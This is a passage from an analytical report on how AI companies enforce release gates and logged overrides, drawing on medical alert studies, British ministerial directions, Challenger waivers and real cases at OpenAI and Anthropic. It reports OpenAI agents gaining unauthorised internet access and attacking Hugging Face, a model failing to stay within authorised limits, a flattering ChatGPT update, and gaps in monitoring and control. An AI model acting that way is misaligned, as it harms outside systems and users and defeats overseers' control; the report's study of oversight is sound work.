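CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or said how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were caused by false alerts. The 35-second figure is therefore the company's own. A count of stops and restarts would help outsiders most, since it would show whether people usually investigate a stopped job or just restart it.

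### Comparable systems

No other AI company appears to have published a similarly detailed account of a central stop for its research. In May 2025 Anthropic described a narrower control, saying it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit makes them slow to steal, even if nobody has recognised the attack.

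The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software for running evaluations. AISI's *Control Channel* lists commands for pausing, resuming or cancelling an evaluation, or for letting the current samples finish without starting new ones. The person running the evaluation can easily stop it, but can also resume it without anyone's permission.

In July 2026 OpenAI described a similar arrangement in its products. A monitor watches a model during long tasks and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting round a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can continue if it was a false alarm. The person who can override the pause is therefore the one who wants the work finished. That may be good enough for a pause over a deleted file, but it would be a weak protection against a user who wanted the model to break the restriction.

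### Ways around a gate

Somebody has to be able to repair a release gate, and an administrator who can repair it can usually switch it off. Amazon's compliance mode avoids this problem for stored files, but if nobody could change a release gate, a bug would eventually make it block every release. A company can instead require two administrators from different departments for any change, and have the system notify the outside holder of the log. The two could still work together to disable the gate, but not easily in secret.

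Staff can also work outside the gated system. A gate on public releases does not stop a team from giving a model to a few customers as a "research preview" through another route, or from using a copy of the weights on a computer the gate does not cover. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room. A stronger protection is to keep the weights encrypted and give the key only to computers that run the gate, so a copy elsewhere cannot be used.

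Moving existing work behind a gate can be slow and expensive. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes first. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that builds the gate before it has hundreds of jobs running will probably face lower costs and shorter delays.

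Emergency access can also fail gradually, as engineers come to use it for routine work. Suppose that engineers use break-glass access for 3 of 200 deployments in January and 40 of 200 in June. Real emergencies have probably not increased thirteenfold. More likely, the ordinary route takes too long and engineers are using the emergency route to avoid the delay. Reprimanding them would not make the ordinary route faster, so the company should also find out what is slow and fix it. Meanwhile, it can make each emergency permission expire within hours, alert a second person immediately, and refuse the same engineer another permission until somebody has reviewed the last one.

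A floor should have no emergency bypass. If an emergency label could let through a filter score of 80, the floor would become a check that can be overridden. The company can still respond quickly to an emergency if its gate never blocks actions that restrict a model or take it out of service.

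## Whether recorded overrides change what people do

Software can block the release of a model that failed a test until the chief executive signs and gives a reason. Supporters of logged overrides expect that people who have to sign and explain will make fewer bad decisions, and that the company will learn from their explanations which of its checks need fixing.

AI companies offer little evidence on either point. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them. Hospitals have much better data because their computers record each time a doctor overrides a warning.

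### Asking doctors for a reason

The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) later followed it up in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*. The trial covered illnesses such as colds and flu, which antibiotics don't help. In some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt to type a justification into the patient's record. They could still prescribe the drug, so the prompt worked much like a logged override.

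Over 18 months, the share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, where clinicians had only received education about the guidelines. After adjusting for this and for earlier trends, the researchers attributed a drop of 7 percentage points to the prompt (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A before-and-after comparison without control practices would have attributed a drop of 18 percentage points to it.

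The effect faded when the prompts stopped. Over the next 12 months the rate in those practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control practices kept improving, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. The rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% among other clinicians in the trial, who had received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' explanation that careful prescribing may have become part of how these clinicians saw themselves. An AI company could try both methods by keeping the override form permanently and regularly sending senior staff figures on their own overrides.

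Other trials are less encouraging. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot, found that prescribing for similar illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but it found no significant link between the fall and the justification prompt or either of the other methods. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 randomised trials of prompts, reminders and default settings in medical record systems. Only one of the 11 trials that tried to get clinicians to do less of something reported an improvement, compared with about 55% of the trials that encouraged them to do more. Measures of record-keeping improved much more reliably, so record-keeping may be easier to change than other behaviour.

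It is also unclear why the prompt worked in the larger trial. Clinicians may have thought harder because colleagues could read their reasons, or they may just have wanted to avoid typing. Ten minutes of paperwork will not deter a chief executive who faces a $20 million delay, so the result is useful to an AI company only if knowing that colleagues could read the reasons explains at least part of the effect.

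### What people write when they override

Many of the reasons doctors record for overriding alerts in hospital software are useless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. For 38% of the overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected" from a menu, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert. They typed a reason in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

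Yet two pharmacists who examined 307 of the overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample had similar numbers of most alert types, so this is not an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. The pharmacists approved only 16 of the 37 overrides of alerts about new drug allergies. A reviewer who had only the typed reasons could not have told the dangerous overrides from the harmless ones.

The reason someone records for an override may be sensible but untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) looked at 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often in a group of primary care practices. The researchers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the clinician had promised to "monitor as recommended", but the patients' records showed that the clinician did so in only 43 of them. Clinicians who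 override less often may do better.

The promised monitoring was a compensating control, but in most of these cases it was recorded on the form and not carried out. An AI company should therefore check its own compensating controls both before a release and a couple of weeks after it.

An organisation can learn a lot from honest comments about a check, even if the check has failed. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied alerts that encouraged clinicians to reduce diabetes medication for older patients. In a randomised trial, the alerts and related prompts had made no significant difference. Clinicians left optional comments on only 764 of 66,634 alerts, but these helped to explain the failure. In 308 comments they disagreed with the guideline behind the alert, and in 203 they complained that the alert didn't fit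 their work, for instance because another doctor was responsible for the medication. Annoyed people are more likely to comment, so comments are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a check than for estimating how many people object to it.

### Records that somebody visibly reads

Most electronic record systems give hospital staff break-glass access to patients' files. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves in this way and had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records. A reviewer would struggle to find the abuses among so many entries.

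An American hospital tested whether a warning email stops employees who have opened patients' records without permission from doing it again. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say it had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. Within the seven-month study, 2% of those emailed did it again, compared with 40% of the 225 who received no email.

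The system had recorded both groups, so the difference came from the email. This is good evidence that a log deters people more when they can see that somebody reads it. However, one of the researchers worked at Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring software, and the paper describes the trial as non-randomised although it also reports choosing the recipients at random. An email saying that the board has seen an override may also worry the chief executive who signed it much less, because he was using a power the company gave him, while the employees had broken a clear rule.

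### When having to justify a decision helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many psychology experiments on accountability. The review concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if this person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and the decision process than about a particular result.

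Without these conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgement towards it, and people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their decision. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects decisions but that the effect is "not always good". Hall (2015) notes in a review that it can strengthen biases as well as weaken them.

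Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, but *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The chief executive in the filter example is in a poor position by these standards. He promised customers a Thursday launch before he saw the test result, and he probably knows whether the chair of the board's safety committee also wants the launch. Filling in the form may therefore lead him to write a better defence of a decision he has already made.

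When a company sets a launch date, its chief executive could list the test results that would make him postpone, and he would later have to explain any departure from that list. The board could also wait until he has signed before choosing the reviewer, so that he can't tailor what he writes to a reviewer whose opinions he knows. Nobody appears to have tested either measure in an AI company, but both follow fairly directly from the experiments.

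### Ministerial directions in Britain

The British government has used a form of logged override for decades. The most senior official in each department is normally its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that breaches the Treasury's standards, the official must object and ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official can object that the spending is outside the department's legal powers or budget, falls short of proper standards of public conduct, is poor value for money, or can't be carried out as planned. According to the government's *Ministerial Directions* collection, the default since 2011 has been for departments to publish these orders.

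If a direction must stay confidential, the accounting officer sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, with the reasons for secrecy and the expected publication date, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. An AI company could do the same when the record of an override describes a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

The counts below come from Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament; the Institute for Government, a think tank; and Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

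| Period | Directions issued |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1999 | 25, with between none and five a year |
| Coalition government, 2010 to 2015 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |

The low number under the coalition cannot safely be credited to publication, because the number later rose while the presumption of publication was still in force. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Officials could not confirm that the schemes were good value, and ministers decided to go ahead anyway. Many people would consider that a proper use of an override, since waiting for better evidence would also have done harm.

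Politics also affects how many directions ministers issue. Before the pandemic, Northern Ireland's ministers had issued 36 and Scotland's only five, according to agendaNi's *Ministerial directions*, although Scotland has far more people. A difference of that size between two AI companies would be hard to interpret without knowing how each makes decisions.

The procedure probably does deter some bad spending. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers who receive such a warning normally choose another option. This is an informed observer's judgement, not a measurement. The published count leaves out every warning that worked, so it can't show how often this happens. An AI company could avoid this gap by also counting override requests that were withdrawn or refused.

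Directions also protect officials who object, which gives them a selfish reason to put their objections on record. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that officials seek a formal order as protection in case a parliamentary committee questions them. A head of testing at an AI company would have a similar reason to record her objections if she expected somebody outside management to ask what she had advised.

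### The waivers before Challenger

NASA's records before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger show how a logged override can fail even when people follow the procedure. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets so that hot gas could not escape. Engineers found damaged seals after several flights. After one in April 1985, they found that a main seal had failed completely and its backup was damaged.

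NASA responded that summer with a formal launch constraint, which meant no shuttle should launch until someone had resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The booster project manager then waived it for six flights in a row, all of which returned safely. On 28 January 1986 Challenger took off in unusually cold weather, against the initial advice of the booster manufacturer's engineers. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

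The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The record had not reached anyone with both the power and a reason to stop the flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called what had happened the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat repeated exceptions as normal because they see no harm from them. In her account, each time NASA's managers accepted some damage to the seals, the decision became a precedent for the next, and they were not knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule. A log can contribute to this normalisation, because a signed waiver from last month makes the next one look routine.

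Doctors sometimes reason in the same way. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that one of the two most common reasons for overriding a drug alert was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. This can be a good reason, since a patient's history helps show whether they have an allergy. It is a much weaker reason when the feared event is rare and each new case differs from the last.

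### How little a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that every flight had the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1−*p*)²⁴. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the chance equal to 5%:

(1−*p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

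The 95% upper bound on the risk is about 12%, or roughly one flight in nine. If the true risk had been higher, NASA would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 24 safe flights. Any smaller risk fits the record better. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound, which here is 12.5%.

| Uneventful trials | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
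| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers tended to put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights did little to show who was right, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of completing them all without a loss.

The six waived flights were even weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but Challenger took off in colder weather than any shuttle before it. AI companies have a similar problem when each new model is more capable than the last, because twenty-four harmless overrides for older models may provide very little evidence about the next one.

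The managers could have learned more from near misses, the flights that ended safely even though the seals had not performed as designed. An AI company should likewise look at what happened after each override, including how many dangerous requests got past the filter, even if nobody was hurt.

### Reading an override log

Suppose the invented company's staff recorded 80 failed checks last year and its executives overrode 24 of them, 16 in the week before a launch. To judge whether deadline pressure led to more overrides, a reviewer needs to know how many of the 80 checks failed in those launch weeks. If 48 did, executives overrode 33% of failures in launch weeks and 25% in the rest of the year, a small difference. If only 20 did, the rates are 80% and 13%, and the board should be worried.

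The reviewer should also calculate the override rate for each check separately. A high rate may mean that people are reckless or that the check is poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. However, the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported average override rates of 46% to 96%, and experts considered anywhere from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. The override rate can show a company which checks to investigate, but somebody then has to examine a sample of the cases.

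Ideally, people override less often when more is at stake. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found a modest difference in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. AI company executives who override checks for biological weapons as readily as checks for rude answers are probably not weighing the risks.

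Overrides may also cluster around a few people. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied warnings about drugs for patients with weak kidneys. Of 584 prescribers, 40 set off almost half the warnings. But reviewers judged 28% of the most frequent overriders' decisions appropriate, against 32% for the others, so they were not clearly worse at deciding. In a company where only the chief executive can approve overrides, his name will be on all of them, so which teams keep asking and whether he ever refuses are more useful to know.

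Reasons that recur in the log also deserve attention. If the chief executive writes "textbook material only" for five models, he may have found a flaw in the test, which the company should then fix, or he may be copying his last entry. The reviewer can find out which by reading the transcripts for two or three cases.

### A log with no overrides

Suppose the following year's log contains no overrides. The board might take this as proof that the company has become more careful, and it may be right. If staff recorded 30 failed checks and the company repaired, delayed or dropped the model each time, people are respecting the checks. Having to sign may even have discouraged some override requests.

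If there were no failed checks either, the tests may have become too easy. The board can find out by having an outsider prepare a filter with a known weakness and submit it for testing without telling the test team. If the filter passes, the company needs a harder test.

Entries may also be missing. In 2002 a Treasury minister apologised to Parliament because an official list of ministerial directions had left one out (Hansard, 2002). That was a short list of formal letters, and an AI company could more easily lose track of an approval given by phone. To look for missing entries, an auditor can match each model running on the company's servers to its test report. Any model that failed a check and is running anyway should have an override in the log.

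## How deadline pressure gets past a check without an override

An auditor who looks for models running despite a failed check will miss those that never formally failed one. In the invented company, the product lead could have given the testers two days instead of ten, so that they tried only the easiest attacks. She could also have called the release a minor update that needs no filter test. Either way, the model launches on Thursday with no override signed or logged.

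AI companies have had real cases like these. Outsiders know about them from journalists' unnamed sources, former employees and the companies' own later accounts, which are not equally trustworthy. People have blamed a deadline in only some of the cases.

### Less time for the same test

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had sent staff invitations to a launch party before it began testing the model for catastrophic risks, and had then squeezed those tests into a single week. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. According to the Journal's sources, executives wanted to launch before Google's event.

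A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests told the Post that the schedule had been compressed and that this was not the best way to do it, but said the tests were sufficient. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

The two sides also disagree about the result. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated the model's persuasion as borderline "medium", a level at which the company's framework allowed release.

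Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025). One person had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and said testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR also said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time before the release.

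OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. This defence is reasonable but limited. How much a shorter test matters depends on how quickly testers find problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in five has a certain dangerous ability, and that when a model has it, testers have a 50% chance of finding it in any four weeks of testing. If they find nothing, the company can lower its estimate of the danger, but how much depends heavily on how long they tested.

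| Length of a test that finds nothing | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test | 20% |
| 1 week | 17% |
| 4 weeks | 11% |
| 12 weeks | 3% |

A week of testing barely changes the estimate, yet decision-makers receive the same result, "nothing found", in every case. If automation makes testers four times as fast, one week is equivalent to four, and OpenAI's defence succeeds. But automated tests mostly find what somebody has already thought to look for, and a person who finds something in the second month may have needed that long to think of it.

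None of this required an override, because OpenAI's framework specified which risks to test for but set no minimum testing time. A team that finished in a week had followed the same procedure as one that took three months.

### Deciding that the check does not apply

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models by either company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, before its public release, without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed this when the article appeared and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

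Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, also reports that the test used GPT-4 and skipped the approval. In her account, the company's directors learned of it only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting in which management had not mentioned it.

Hagey describes a different problem with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said this model did not need to go to the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman lied or misunderstood a conversation, because the supposed exemption existed only as one executive's statement to another.

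In a similar episode in the book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, and the written evidence showed that the joint board had approved only one.

Companies have also used a model's label to explain why a duty to publish a safety report did not apply. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before and told TechCrunch that it had not yet published a report because the release was "experimental". Google said it had tested the model, and published a report some weeks later.

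Both labels may have been accurate. GPT-4.1 was less capable in some respects than models OpenAI had already released, and a company must be able to exempt small changes from a full review. But the people who choose the label usually want the release to go ahead, and calling a model "experimental" takes much less courage than signing a statement that it failed a test. In the invented company, the product lead would have to persuade the chief executive to override the filter check, but might be able to classify the release alone.

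### Warnings with no power to block

Some checks produce a warning that nobody is obliged to act on. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and that the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. It launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

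The New York Times gave a similar account that November. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to please, but that OpenAI chose it anyway because users who tried it were more likely to come back. OpenAI did not blame a deadline. People whose evidence looked stronger overruled the testers, which can happen even without time pressure.

OpenAI then changed its launch rule. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they are hard to measure and the trial results are good. Somebody still has to decide whether a doubt is serious enough, but under the new rule that person has to approve the behaviour, not just reject the objection.

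Another warning went unheeded in 2026, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. Citing OpenAI's technical review, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in an evaluation. On-call staff looked into it and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A different team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access a month earlier.

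OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says this is clearer in hindsight. The staff on call may have made a reasonable decision with what they knew that day, though outsiders would find that hard to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, six days at its offices and limited their investigation to the attack itself, excluding what had led up to it.

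The staff on call did essentially what the chief executive in the invented example does on Wednesday. They saw a warning, judged it less serious than it looked, and let the work go on. But he has to sign an override because, under his company's rule, a score of 94 stops the release. If no rule requires an evaluation to stop after an alert, staff can let it continue without an override.

### Steps that people missed

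A company can also just fail to do what its procedure requires. Anthropic published a short list of such failures in October 2024, after its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to note changes to its provisional tests. In some evaluations it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance, so the tests could have understated its abilities.

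Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It said it had spent the three extra days improving the tests, and that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds that the weaker techniques did not matter. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic was assessing itself.

The list is more useful than its contents suggest, because few companies have published anything like it. It also shows how a missed step differs from an override, since nobody had to decide that the evaluations could be late. They became late when the date passed, and the company recorded this only because somebody later compared the policy with what had happened. Anthropic concluded that it should track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. More flexibility is sensible if the old deadlines were arbitrary, but a company that loosens a rule each time it misses one will eventually appear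 fully compliant even if its practices haven't improved.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the three-day delay, but outsiders can spot a missed step if the company has announced a date. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed its May deadline, and xAI published the framework in August.

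### Monitoring that was not running

In the most serious case, OpenAI already used a system to examine its models' actions and written reasoning, but was not running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face. The June alert came from a separate security tool that watched computers and networks.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the gap arose because the company had concentrated this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely models that employees were using internally and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or every other use of a model with tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

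OpenAI's post does not identify who decided which work was risky enough to monitor, or whether the cost of monitoring influenced them. There may have been no single decision. Engineers could have set up monitoring for the obvious cases first and never returned to the rest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed and told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

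By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It had required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools since 7 August. Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though OpenAI notes that this varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, a job that needs 1,000 hours of processor time to run a model would need about 200 more for monitoring. This considerable expense gives teams an ongoing reason to argue that their own work is low-risk.

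It doesn't prove that haste or cost-cutting caused the gap. Pachocki attributes the gap to a mistake about capability, which people can make without being in a hurry. California, in its lawsuit, blames the company's culture instead, and ITPro reports that the attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### OpenAI's pauses

Companies have also stopped work at considerable cost to themselves. Where a written rule was the reason they stopped, these cases help show whether such rules can hold under pressure.

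The framework's rule about halting at the Critical threshold may have required part of OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026, because the company thought Astra might have reached that threshold.

But the pause does not match the rule closely. It covered other models as well as Astra, and it began while the evidence about Astra was still preliminary. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the new security standard. OpenAI described the pause as taking "the time necessary" to meet higher standards, not as complying with the instruction to halt. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Most of the pause seems to have been its leaders' choice, with the rule as one of several reasons.

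OpenAI has not published the total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate leaves out the cost of idle researchers and delayed products. When OpenAI moved paused projects to more secure systems, it put safety and alignment research first, so other teams waited longest.

The 11-day stop in September went further than OpenAI's August rule required. The rule tells staff to pause an activity when they can't quickly dismiss a serious alert, so it would have stopped only the training run that had reached the internet. The leaders appear to have decided to stop the other runs too, which was probably sound, since those runs might have had the same weakness.

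In its September proposal on safety documentation for training runs, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. If it adopts the framework, the next such stop could be required.

That September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

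This is the closest real case to the invented company's filter, because a test went badly shortly before a planned release and the release did not happen. It is unclear whether a rule prevented the release. The 2025 framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but none for staying within authorised limits. The launch rule OpenAI adopted after the flattery episode lets unreliable behaviour block a release, but leaves the judgement to the company. The decision also came within days of the September incident, when a release would have been unusually hard to defend.

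### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before pre-training begins. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, which is how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions.

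The raised standard works somewhat like a floor, since training can't start until Anthropic meets it. But no published rule obliged Anthropic to wait, and its leaders set the standard and will decide when the company has met it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, but he could also be satisfied sooner.

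Anthropic gives up real progress by delaying. It moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had moved before, and some were senior technical leaders. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

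Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cautions that the rise is weak evidence of investors' views, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

The same post makes a stronger criticism, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement to investors could have serious legal consequences. But an outsider cannot tell whether the run would have started in November anyway, or whether it was late for some other reason.

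This delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because no alarming discovery came first. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, because no customer had timed a product to the start of a training run and Anthropic could move the date without breaking a promise. Tech Trenches also notes that the company released two new models on 9 November. However, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

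A precise rule did not clearly force a company to stop against its leaders' wishes in any of these cases. Leaders can evidently accept delays of weeks when they are worried enough. A company needs a safety minimum for when its leaders should be worried but are not, and these stops are little evidence of whether one would hold then.

### Making a shortcut need a signature

The stops became public largely because leaders wanted credit for them or had to explain them, while the shortcuts came out through leaks, a biography and investigations after something had gone wrong. A company that wants to know about its own shortcuts sooner has to change what happens by default when nobody acts.

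An override can be recorded only when a rule has first required work to stop. No rule required this when OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4o in a week or let the June evaluation continue. The remedy is to treat missing evidence as a failed check. If a test report, an approval or a running monitor is missing, work stops until somebody supplies it or signs an approval to continue without it.

| What reportedly happened | Rule that would have produced a record |
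|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week | Each test has a minimum length, and shortening it needs an override |
| An executive said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Every new model needs a review unless the reviewers sign an exemption |
| Testers had doubts about the April 2025 update | A written objection blocks the launch until a named executive answers it |
| Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late | Software opens an entry on the day a deadline passes, and somebody must explain it |
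| Staff let an evaluation continue after the June 2026 alert | The evaluation pauses unless a named person records why it may continue |
| No system was monitoring what the model did | A job that gives a model tools cannot start without a monitor or a signed exemption |

The rule for exemptions would have helped most in the GPT-4 Turbo case. Murati would not have needed to ask a lawyer what he had said, because the joint board would have either signed an exemption or refused to. In the Hugging Face case, a signed exemption would have named the person who thought the model was too weak to need monitoring and given their reasons. Someone might then have noticed that the reasons were out of date. The approved safety cases that OpenAI's Control Room now requires are a step in this direction.

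Under these rules, an executive determined to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference could still have signed for a one-week test. But he would have had to write that one week was enough, and the head of testing could have written beside it that her staff had no time to check their results. The directors would then have had both statements before the launch instead of reading about the dispute in a newspaper two months later.

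A release gate is harder to enforce on a partner company. If Microsoft already had a copy of GPT-4, a gate at OpenAI could not have stopped Microsoft from testing it in India. The two companies would have needed the same gate on both sets of computers, or at least an agreement that Microsoft's systems would not serve the model without signed approval from the joint board.

The obvious objection is that this requires many signatures. Suppose a company runs 300 jobs a week in which models use tools, and 60 of them are too simple to need a monitor. Anyone who has to sign 60 exemptions a week will soon stop reading them, and the record will be as uninformative as when hospital doctors chose "physician approved override" from a menu.

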